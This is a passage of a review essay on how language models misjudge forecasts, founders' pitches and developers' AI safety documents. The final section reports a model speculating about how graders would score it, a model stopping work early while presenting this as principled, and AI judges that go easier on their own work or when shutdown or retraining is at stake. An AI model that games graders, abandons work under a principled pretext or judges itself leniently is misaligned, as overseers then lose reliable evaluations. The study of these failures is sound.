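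*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested a more realistic combination of a number and a text. Models forecast whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. Relevant documents improved the forecasts, and the probabilities became better calibrated when the prompt also gave the current market price as a starting point for the model to evaluate.

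Warning the model about optimism seemed to help less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they describe as removing about a third of its +10.0 Skew. But this compares a change in the average estimate with Skew, which is the sum of two answers minus 100. If both answers fell by 3.5 points, Skew would fall by 7. A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, so its Skew wouldn't change. The warning had some effect, but "a third" is not a reliable measure of how much optimism it removed.

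### News about the war in Ukraine

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, tested much larger bodies of text against an outside standard, the prices on the prediction market Polymarket. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. The researchers used 111 Polymarket questions about the war in Ukraine, of which 65 were about territory, such as whether one side would control a certain city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Models forecast each price up to seven days ahead, at about eight dates per question.

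The researchers changed only what the models could read. The table shows the average error in the seven-day territorial forecasts, compared with assuming that the price would stay the same. A negative figure means the model did better than this assumption.

| Material supplied | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market overview and current price | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% |
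| The same, with a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% |
| The same, with English news instead of the chart | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% |
| Chart, English news, war map and traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% |
| All of these, with Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% |

With only the overview and price, the three models' forecasts of territorial capture were on average 2.0 percentage points too high, judged by the later market price. With all the English-language material, they were 3.4 points too high. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Flash increase could be due to chance. When the English material made a model raise its forecast, the rise was wrong 64–72% of the time.

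Khandoga and colleagues also tested a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data extended past the events in question. Its forecasts from the price alone were only 0.35 points too high, which suggests that it had learned many of the outcomes in training. But when the English material raised its forecasts, the rise was wrong 72% of the time, as often as for the worst of the other models. They conclude that the error comes from the text, not from the models' lack of information about the outcomes.

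Comparing these error rates with 50% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes". If the market correctly prices a contract at 10%, the price will end at zero nine times out of ten, so a forecaster who raised estimates at random would usually be wrong. A fairer comparison would be with random increases on the same questions. The fourth model was also only slightly less accurate overall with the English material. Its error was 9.4% lower than that of the no-change assumption, compared with 10.4% lower without the material.

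Two other checks are more convincing. The same kinds of English material did not worsen the forecasts about diplomacy, so extra text doesn't simply make every forecast worse. The researchers also reversed the territorial questions, asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture a place. A habit of agreeing with the question would raise both answers. When the fourth model's two answers were inconsistent, it seems to have lowered both in nearly every case, the opposite of what that habit would produce.

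The effect is small, however. A rise of 1.4 points would rarely change a decision, and the consistent lean accounted for only 2–9% of the models' squared error. The rest came from scatter in both directions. The English material also included traders' comments and a war map, either of which may be partly responsible, because news alone reduced accuracy less than the full collection did for all three models. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

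The market is an imperfect standard too. Its prices for Russian captures averaged 3.5 points above the rate at which captures occurred. Since the models' forecasts were higher still, Khandoga and colleagues argue that the true distortion is probably larger than they measured. That correction is very uncertain because so few questions resolved "yes". Each of the 65 questions changes the capture rate by about 1.5 points, so roughly two more captures would have removed most of the market's apparent error.

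The slant in these articles may arise because reporters find an advance more newsworthy than a front line that hasn't moved. It is not advocacy, because nobody wrote the articles to sway a forecaster. The models' reasoning contained the idea "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and "if Ukraine succeeds" never, although questions about Russian captures would produce some of that imbalance whatever the articles said.

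Slant from a trusted source may be harder to discount than slant from an obvious partisan. Forecasts that cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, got the direction of the price right 51% of the time. Those that cited Russian officials, whose statements the models often introduced as claims, were right 62% of the time. But the think tank may write most about the battles that are hardest to predict, so this comparison can't show that its reports caused the errors.

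Adding Ukrainian sources reduced the average lean from 3.4 to 3.2 points, which reversed about a seventh of the increase that the English material had caused. These sources included the Ukrainian army's daily reports, military bloggers and defence news, so they represent one side in the war. All three models became more accurate about territory, but the improvement could be due to chance. On diplomacy, the error rose by about 6% for both Gemini models, probably because military reports contain little about negotiations.

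### What news does to other forecasts

Other studies compare forecasts made with and without news. Many use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.25.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that retrieved news articles sharply raised small models' probability estimates. Of their 500 resolved questions, 15% had the answer "yes". Qwen 2.5 7B gave an average probability of 33% without news, already more than twice the base rate, and 49% with it. The model became very slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than answering 50% every time. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. A prompt that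 stressed base rates, combined with stricter filtering of the articles, lowered the average to 39%.

Even balanced articles raised the estimates. Lu and Zhang had a model write five articles per question that gave equal weight to developments on each side, and adding them raised the average forecast by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the forecaster. One-sided fabricated articles moved the forecasts much further. These models seem to treat coverage of a possibility as evidence that it will happen. An investor's model could make the same mistake with a pitch that discusses the risks fairly, because the pitch describes success in so much detail.

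Larger models respond less predictably to added context. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions, each with and without ten news snippets. Averaged over the four models, the snippets raised accuracy from 47% to 59% in finance and from 52% to 59% in sport, but lowered it from 63% to 49% in entertainment and from 68% to 58% in technology. Overall accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. Each category had only 25 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

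In one case, a model without news predicted with a confidence of 0.85 that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines suggesting that such a rise was likely, it predicted with a confidence of 0.65 that they would, and was wrong. The headlines were about what might happen, but the question required the tariffs to be in force. A pitch full of planned launches and expected contracts could mislead a model in the same way.

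News usually helps when it contains facts that bear directly on the question. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), web access improved the average Brier score for football forecasts by 4%, from 0.535 to 0.512. The gain was much larger in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), where models with research tools scored about 0.61 late in an event, compared with 0.77 for models without them. The two studies' scores aren't comparable because they used different questions. In *Forecast-Dojo*, most of the improvement came when a lot of new evidence had appeared since the previous forecast, and almost none came when little had. This pattern is what we would expect if the models were learning from evidence, and it is hard to explain by absorption alone.

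Market prices can be more useful to a forecasting model than news articles. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models news, market prices, both or neither for 100 events. News improved the average forecast, but models with only prices did almost as well as models with both. A price combines the judgements of many people who have read the news and have money at stake. Most start-ups have no such price, so an investor needs another way to check the founder's account.

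A model's written explanation does not reliably show what its estimate depends on. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles one at a time from the prompts of a small model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. An investor could therefore read a sober explanation that never mentions the founder's projections, even though the estimate depends on them. Deleting a passage and asking again is a more direct way to test its influence.

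Newer models' errors may come more from missing information than from misreading what they are given. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four search services returned for 150 open questions in September 2026, then gave models the same saved results after the outcomes were known. All the models were less accurate than the market. Changing the search service altered the Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where a model was furthest behind the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. Their searches looked for base rates and for reasons why the likely outcome might not happen, both of which a model given only a founder's pitch will usually lack.

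## Do models overrate start-ups and projects described by their founders?

Founders' pitches are hard to judge, partly because large successes are rare. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) counts a start-up as successful if it sells or lists on a stock market for more than $500 million, or raises more than that from investors. It puts the success rate at the earliest funding stage at 1.9%. A careful judge starting from that rate would raise the estimate to 50% only if companies that succeed were about 52 times as likely to make such a pitch as companies that fail.

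The founder also chooses every fact in the pitch. Unlike a trial report, a pitch has no primary outcome that a reader could notice is missing. Even an honest founder describes the company's future by describing the plan, which tends to make success look more likely than it is.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects, even when they know that similar projects have overrun. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained this tendency in "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts" (1993) by distinguishing two ways to forecast. Someone who takes the *inside view* thinks through the plan, its steps and the likely obstacles, while someone who takes the *outside view* ignores most of these details and looks at how similar projects turned out.

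Their main example was a team, including Kahneman, that was designing a school course on decision-making. Members estimated that it would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished after eight years.

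A pitch gives a judge little more than the inside view. Suppose the dental company's plan has five steps, such as hiring a sales team and signing a chain of clinics, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones do. Every step looks likely, but the chance that all five work is only 33%.

*Reference-class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, and starts from that record, adjusting it only for strong evidence that this project is different. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) collected such a record for 258 transport projects, whose costs averaged 28% more than the estimates at the time of the decision to build. A forecaster who knew only this would expect a new project budgeted at $100 million to cost about $128 million.

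Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that the low estimates were mostly deliberate, while Kahneman and Lovallo explained them as sincere. The outside view corrects for both deliberate and sincere errors. Distrusting people with something to gain works less well against sincere optimism, because a founder who doesn't mean to mislead anyone can still be far too hopeful.

The reference class is hard to choose because the dental company could be compared with all start-ups, with software companies, or with software companies that have 40 customers, and the success rates of these groups could be very different.

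### Success predicted for 47 of 50 start-ups

Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024), in *SSFF*, found that GPT-4o was far too optimistic about start-ups. They gave it 50 start-ups, of which 10 had succeeded by reaching a valuation above $500 million. For each one, the model saw information about the founders and a description of under 100 words. It identified all 10 successes, but only 21% of its predictions of success were right, and its overall accuracy was 26%. These figures mean it predicted success for 47 of the 50. Predicting failure every time would have been 80% accurate.

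Wang and colleagues attribute the overrating to the model's trust in founders' claims. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never removed the claims or rewrote them in neutral language. GPT-4o might have favoured the answer "successful" regardless of the description. It might also have applied a lower bar for success than a $500 million valuation. The paper doesn't print the prompt, so readers can't check whether it specified that threshold.

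Their own system combined several model "analysts" with web searches and statistical models trained on other start-ups. The prompt for its final recommendation included a warning that few start-ups succeed. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the system raised accuracy from 24% to 50%, but it still predicted success for 33 of the 50 start-ups. It changed so many things at once that we can't tell from the improvement what caused the original error.

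Another prompt in the system gave the model a potentially misleading base rate by stating that 39% of first-time founders with 10 to 15 years of experience succeed. That figure came from a sample that Wang and colleagues chose so that half the founders were successful. Adjusted with Bayes' rule, the figure falls to about 14% for a pool like their 50 start-ups, where a fifth succeeded, and about 1% for a pool where 1.9% succeed. An investor who gives a model a success rate therefore needs to check which companies the rate was calculated from.

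### What founders' own words add

What founders write can help predict whether a start-up succeeds, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* (Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs, 2024) used 20,172 profiles from Crunchbase, a database where start-ups present themselves to investors. The researchers trained a classifier on structured facts, such as a company's age, sector and past funding, then added the text in which each company describes itself. Adding the text raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, from 72.0% to 74.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

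Some of these descriptions contain real information. For example, one company says it insures every training session booked through its site, which a reader couldn't learn from the company's age and sector.

However, the classifier, which was built on an older language model called BERT, had an advantage over an LLM judge. It had learned from thousands of known outcomes how well each kind of description predicted success, whereas an LLM judge that reads one pitch has to guess how far to discount it. The study also counted raising money from investors as success, and a persuasive description can help a company do that. Promotional language might therefore predict success in this study but reveal little about whether a company will ever make a profit.

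### Founder profiles without a pitch

Chen and colleagues tested what models predict when there is no pitch. Their benchmark, VCBench, contains 9,000 anonymised profiles of American founders, built from structured records of their education, jobs and previous companies. It includes enough successful founders to make the success rate 9%, because a rate of 1.9% would have left too few successes to measure well.

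The table shows how nine models did. The share predicted to succeed follows from the other two columns and the 9% success rate.

| Model | Predicted to succeed | Predictions of success that were right | Successful founders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
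| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 29.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| o3 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 59.1% | 3.0% |

Three models predicted success far too often and six predicted it too rarely, so the models did not share an optimism about founders. GPT-4o predicted success for 5% of these founders, but for 94% of the start-ups in the study by Wang and colleagues, which used a similar definition of success. We would expect this difference if the descriptions of the companies had caused GPT-4o's optimism in that study. But the two studies also used different companies and information, and neither paper includes the prompt used for these predictions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

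Whether a model predicts success too often also depends on how many of the founders it judges succeed. If GPT-4o kept the same hit and false-alarm rates in a group where only 1.9% of founders succeed, it would predict success for about 4% of them, twice as many as actually succeed, and only about 7% of those predictions would be right. A model that looks too cautious on VCBench could therefore be too optimistic for an investor who reads every pitch.

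Language models still dominated VCBench's public leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026). A model can rank high even if it predicts success much more or less often than it occurs. The leaderboard uses F0.5, which combines the last two columns of the table and gives more weight to the first of them. o3 scored 20.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20.1%, although Gemini predicted success about 20 times as often as o3.

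Language models can forecast start-up success poorly even without a founder's pitch. In *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), a language model that read founder profiles without any training examples had an F0.5 score of 13%, while a simple rule based on whether the founder had already sold or listed a company scored 29%. In *PHBench* (2026), Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen gave three Gemini models launch-day figures, such as votes and rankings, for products on the website Product Hunt. With names and descriptions removed, all three were worse than a simple statistical model at ranking which companies would soon raise a Series A, typically a start-up's first large funding round, and the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst. However, unlike the Gemini models, the statistical model had learned from past launches.

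### Real pitch decks and a newer model

In the most recent study of actual pitches, *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) had GPT-6 Luna score the original pitch decks of 142 companies that a British investment fund had backed at least three years earlier. The fund had since written off 43 of the companies, while 22 were worth more than twice what it had paid. The model read each deck along with web pages and company records, then rated six categories, such as the founders and the market, from 0 to 100.

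GPT-6 Luna gave an average score of 67.5 to the companies that the fund later wrote off and 79.8 to those that more than doubled in value. The scoring instructions described 55–74 as "credible with open questions" and 75 or more as at least clearly strong. The scores therefore differed between the groups to some extent, but the failures still scored fairly well on average.

This looks like optimism, particularly because the model had hindsight. Its training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes, and the company records showed each company's current status, including whether it had dissolved. However, the scores aren't probabilities. Every company had also already persuaded the fund's analysts to invest, so many of those that failed may have looked credible at the time. The model was also instructed not to deduct points for claims that lacked outside support, because a separate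 program would do that later. This could have raised the scores of weak companies regardless of the tone of their decks.

The program capped the scores for factual categories, such as revenue and market size, when no outside source supported them. For most early-stage companies the cap was 78, which is too high to lower a weak company's score of 67. Capping raised the rank correlation between the scores and the companies' later value only from 0.381 to 0.384.

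A second reading by the same model helped more. The model received its earlier scores and evidence, and could lower a score if it named a specific contradiction or implausibility. The average score fell by 4.2 points for the written-off companies but only 1.2 for the best performers, and the correlation rose to 0.435. A flat penalty would have lowered both groups equally. Tang and Carson didn't test whether any second reading would have worked as well, and hindsight may have helped the model find the contradictions. DIALECTIC, another system, goes further by having models argue for and against a start-up.

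Tang and Carson designed their system on the assumption that promotional language inflates scores, but they did not rewrite any decks to test this. A smaller part of their study suggests that overstatement still carries over into the model's reports. When two analysts checked the reports on 20 new applications, 12 of their 29 corrections toned down overstated or only partly supported claims.

### The experiment that would decide it

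No published study appears to have compared models' verdicts on pitches, grant proposals or crowdfunding pages with their verdicts on neutral rewrites of the same texts, though two studies come close.

In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) told GPT-5 to summarise 30 live Kickstarter campaigns neutrally, in about 500 words each. Models then read the summaries in pairs and predicted which project would raise more money. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final results, compared with 0.45 for the best of three investors with business-school training. The neutral summaries evidently kept a lot of useful information. But no model judged the original pages, so the study can't show how their tone would have affected the predictions. Comparing projects in pairs also can't reveal optimism that applies equally to both.

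The summaries kept the founders' selection of facts. One printed example repeats the claim that a donation app checks every charity for "proven outcomes". A neutral tone can make such a claim sound like an established fact.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) made six real grant applications worse in 42 different ways, then checked whether model reviewers noticed. Some changes gave the work an unrealistically short timetable or a lower budget, the errors that the planning fallacy produces. The reviewers usually noticed when a proposal no longer fitted the funder's aims, but mostly missed problems with clarity. The study tests whether models can find flaws in a plan, but not whether confident language makes them overlook flaws.

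A decisive experiment would use at least four versions of each pitch, all produced by the same rewriting model:

- a promotional version with all the founder's facts and claims
- a neutral version with the same facts and claims
- a neutral version without forecasts or claims that nobody can check
- a bare record of the founders' careers, the funding and the revenue

Rewriting the promotional version as well ensures that the first comparison measures tone rather than the effect of rewriting, as in the paper reviews that Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied. A second model could check for invented or altered facts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used this method on reworded transcripts of companies' calls with investors. People should check a sample too, since a model may miss another model's changes.

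For each version, the judge would estimate the probability of a precisely defined outcome, such as making a profit within five years. In half the prompts, it should estimate the probability of failure instead, to cancel any tendency to agree with the question.

The last two versions contain less evidence than the first two, so a careful judge could give the same company different probabilities across versions, but its estimates for each version should still average to the base rate. Suppose 10% of the companies succeed and the model's estimates average 40% for the promotional version, 34% for the neutral one, 20% without the unsupported claims and 16% for the bare record. Tone would then have added 6 points and the unsupported claims 14, and the model would still be 6 points too optimistic on the bare record. If the bare record also averaged 40%, trust in founders' claims couldn't explain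 the optimism.

The experimenters could measure the effect of tone immediately, but the other comparisons depend on how the ventures turn out, which can take years to learn. Using old pitches would be quicker, but models may recognise the companies. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o less thoroughly anonymised founder profiles, the share of its success predictions that were correct rose from 29% to 46%, and they suspect that recognition was the main reason.

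The experimenters should also check how well the judge ranks the companies when given each version. If removing the claims brought the average estimate closer to 10% but made the ranking worse, the claims would contain useful information as well as slant. An investor would then do better to keep the claims and lower all the estimates.

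## How do models judge safety documents and incident reports written by developers?

Like the dental company's founder, an AI developer that publishes a safety document chooses what to tell its readers and gains from a favourable verdict.

Besides system cards, developers write safety cases and incident reports. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. An *incident report* explains what went wrong, why, and what the developer has changed since. Outsiders sometimes review these documents or write their own, but they often depend on the developer for access.

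### What a developer can choose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is a typical example. It has more than 240 pages and covers weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the safety of agents, the model's alignment and welfare, and its general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some contributions from outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Developers can be selective in which tests they run and report. A reader can't tell how many other tests a developer ran, as in the example of three passes chosen from ten, and a card can't include a failure that nobody looked for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that the company's internal evaluations had missed. Because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company now rates the risk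 of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low".

Developers also set the thresholds. Shortly before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace rare, world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The specialist requirement makes the threshold harder to cross, while the lower damage requirement makes it easier. Anthropic printed both versions side by side and called the change a clarification, but a judge that read only "below the threshold" would miss the change.

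In the summary of the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic concedes that the model is less robust than Opus 4.7 in some settings, for example against prompt injection, but adds that its safeguards close the gap in practice. The card's own figures for computer use contradict this. With safeguards and extended reasoning, single attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, the rates were 7.1% and 0.5%, so the safeguards left about two-thirds of the gap. There were only 14 test cases, and Opus 4.8 was the more robust of the two in web browsing. Still, a model that read only the summary would probably conclude, wrongly, that safeguards close the gap in computer use, much as o1 misjudged some cancer trials when it saw only the authors' conclusions.

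Some of the evidence is not in the public documents. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A model that reads only the published report does not have this material. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also found that some headline results depended on methods unavailable to outsiders, but noted that this is common across the industry.

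### A model reviews its maker's report

Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, check a near-final draft of the card's alignment section. Mythos Preview could also read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussions of the assessment, and could direct other agents to help.

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft materially misrepresented anything or left out important concerns, compared with the internal discussions, and requested a short opinion suitable for publication. Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements or evidence of omission in bad faith. But it noted that the draft had concluded that Opus 4.8's habit of speculating about how graders would score it had not affected its outward behaviour, even though no test was designed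 specifically to detect a model gaming its training. It also wanted a clearer account of a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Anthropic published the opinion and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming.

Mythos Preview was much better informed than most judges could be, because it could compare the report with what staff had said in private. However, it assessed whether the report matched those discussions, which is a narrower question than how dangerous Opus 4.8 is. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed a problem, an accurate summary of their discussions would omit it too. The prompt also stressed that Anthropic wanted to be transparent and not to mislead anyone, which could have made the reviewer more trusting.

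When Anthropic didn't ask it to avoid earlier reviews, Mythos Preview found its own review of the previous model's card and wrote a very similar one instead of starting fresh. Reviews that agree from one card to the next may therefore not be independent evidence.

One favourable review can't show whether the reviewer would have caught a misleading draft. Anthropic could test this by deleting a known concern from several drafts and counting how often the reviewer flagged the omission, as Alharbi did with errors planted in research papers. It would also need unaltered drafts, to check that the reviewer didn't flag every draft.

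As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled test comparing models' risk estimates from a developer's safety document with their estimates from a less slanted version of it. The closest studies cover related documents or related biases.

### Reviews of assurance cases

Safety cases are a type of *assurance case*, which engineers can also use to argue that a system is secure or reliable. Engineers have used them for more than fifty years in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The company that builds the system usually writes the case and reviews it first, then a certification authority decides whether to accept it. One case for an air traffic control system ran to more than 500 pages and cited nearly 400 other documents.

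Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used these to write the prompts, and assessed how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to be useful, and the paper concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews.

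In the study, these older models found some faults in a developer's argument. The researchers measured the quality of the reviews, not how much favourable wording or missing evidence changed the verdict, so the study doesn't show whether a persuasive case would lead the models to accept an unsafe system. Human reviewers have a related problem when they must find the argument in hundreds of pages. They may end up commenting on the presentation instead, which a developer can easily improve.

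### Models that go easy on themselves

A model reviewing a safety document may be too lenient if it wrote the document or took the actions described there. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A model wrote a piece of code or took an action, then rated how correct or risky it was. In one condition, the model gave its rating in the same conversation. In another, a user showed it the same work in a new conversation.

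The models were more lenient in the original conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that contained a security flaw introduced by a malicious instruction. They also became worse at telling working code from faulty code. In new conversations, working code had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than faulty code. This fell to 92% when the question came as a follow-up and 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Ratings rose most for the faulty code. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being made to click it than when judging the click in isolation.

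Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 similarly shifted their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of ten when told that Claude had written a transcript, according to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. The bias seems to depend on whether the text appears in the model's own turn in the conversation, not on whether a label says the model wrote it.

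These experiments didn't include reviews of system cards, but as a precaution, a model that drafts a risk assessment shouldn't judge it in the same conversation. Developers could also miss a reviewer's bias toward its own work if they test it only on other models' work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5, it separated good code from bad equally well whether or not the conversation presented the code as Claude's own.

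Mythos Preview was reviewing a document about a different model, so this bias probably had little effect on its verdict. But related models may also share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that most of the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions, which starting a new conversation wouldn't remove.

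### Judges who know what is at stake

Anyone who reads a system card knows that the developer wants to release the model. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when told that their verdicts have consequences. Three open models labelled the same 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe in every run. In some runs, the judges also read a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained or shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

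The largest effects were on borderline responses, such as an accurate account of dangerous chemical reactions with no safety warnings. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge rated unsafe, for prompts from two test sets, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge and test set | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
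| Qwen 2.5 72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

On HarmBench, every notice made every judge more lenient, but the results on WildGuard were mixed. The most striking change was DeepSeek-R1's fall from 33.1% to 23.3% on HarmBench with the deployment notice, yet the same notice made it slightly stricter on WildGuard.

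Gupta and colleagues report that the share of all responses called unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two sets, depending on the judge and notice. Averaging their full results gives smaller falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Some of this leniency was an improvement. On HarmBench, for example, Qwen wrongly called 10% of clearly safe responses unsafe without a notice and 7.3% with one.

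The experiment also lacks a good control. Without a notice, the system prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. Each notice mentioned both a safety evaluation and its consequences, so either could have caused the change. The consequences may not be the whole explanation, because a judge responding to them should have become stricter under the deployment notice, where a high score would release a model to millions of people. A notice that mentioned an evaluation but no consequences would help to separate the two explanations.

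DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning apparently never mentioned the notices. The researchers searched 4,560 pieces of reasoning for terms such as "retrain" and "my verdict will" and found none. But their list also included "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes appear by chance in reasoning about harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

The results suggest leaving the consequences of the verdict out of the prompt when a model judges a system card. They don't show that a developer's document makes a judge lenient, because the judges read single responses and the notice about consequences came from whoever ran the test. The three judges are also older open models.

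### True facts arranged for a purpose

Developers can also use models to help write safety documents. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how a goal changes the way a model presents true facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as choosing an insurance plan, and gave the model three favourable and three unfavourable facts for each. The model summarised the facts twice, once for neutral decision support and once in a role with a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but no instruction to mislead.

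Giving the models a goal hardly changed which facts their summaries included. Across 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, the summaries contained 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones when the model had a goal, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% when it was neutral. The order and wording changed more. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points. The wording became more favourable to the goal for every model, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one example, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

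Two people checked 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which had been written with a goal. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs that the benchmark scored as most distorted, and in 14% on the 25 least distorted. The scores therefore reflect something that readers notice, although many of the high-scoring summaries didn't seem misleading to them.

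A fact-checker that looked only for false or missing statements would usually approve these summaries. But the models had only six facts to cover, so they had little reason to leave any out, whereas a developer writing a system card chooses from a huge number of results. *JANUS* therefore provides little evidence about how much a model would omit from a real card. It also found almost no distortion in legal scenarios for most models, and a safety document might resemble those more than an advertisement.

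*JANUS* tests writers, not judges, so it can't show whether another model would absorb the slant. But its summaries would be well suited to testing this. About 93% of the goal-driven summaries contain all six facts, so they could be paired with neutral summaries that are also complete. After removing pairs in which the goal-driven version adds unsupported claims, researchers could ask a judge to estimate the risk from each version separately. Differences between the estimates would then come mainly from order and wording.

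### Evidence from outside the document

A judge can also look for evidence of risk that the developer didn't supply. The system in *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) takes a description of how someone plans to use AI and a category of risk, such as unfair discrimination. It breaks the claim that the risk applies into smaller claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and weighs the evidence for and against.

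The study compared *LITMUS* with the model GPT-OSS-120B on 320 cases. Of these, 200 were real AI incidents rewritten as plans in which nothing had yet gone wrong. ChatGPT wrote the other 120, in which the named risk was meant not to apply. Each case came with a statement asserting or denying the risk.

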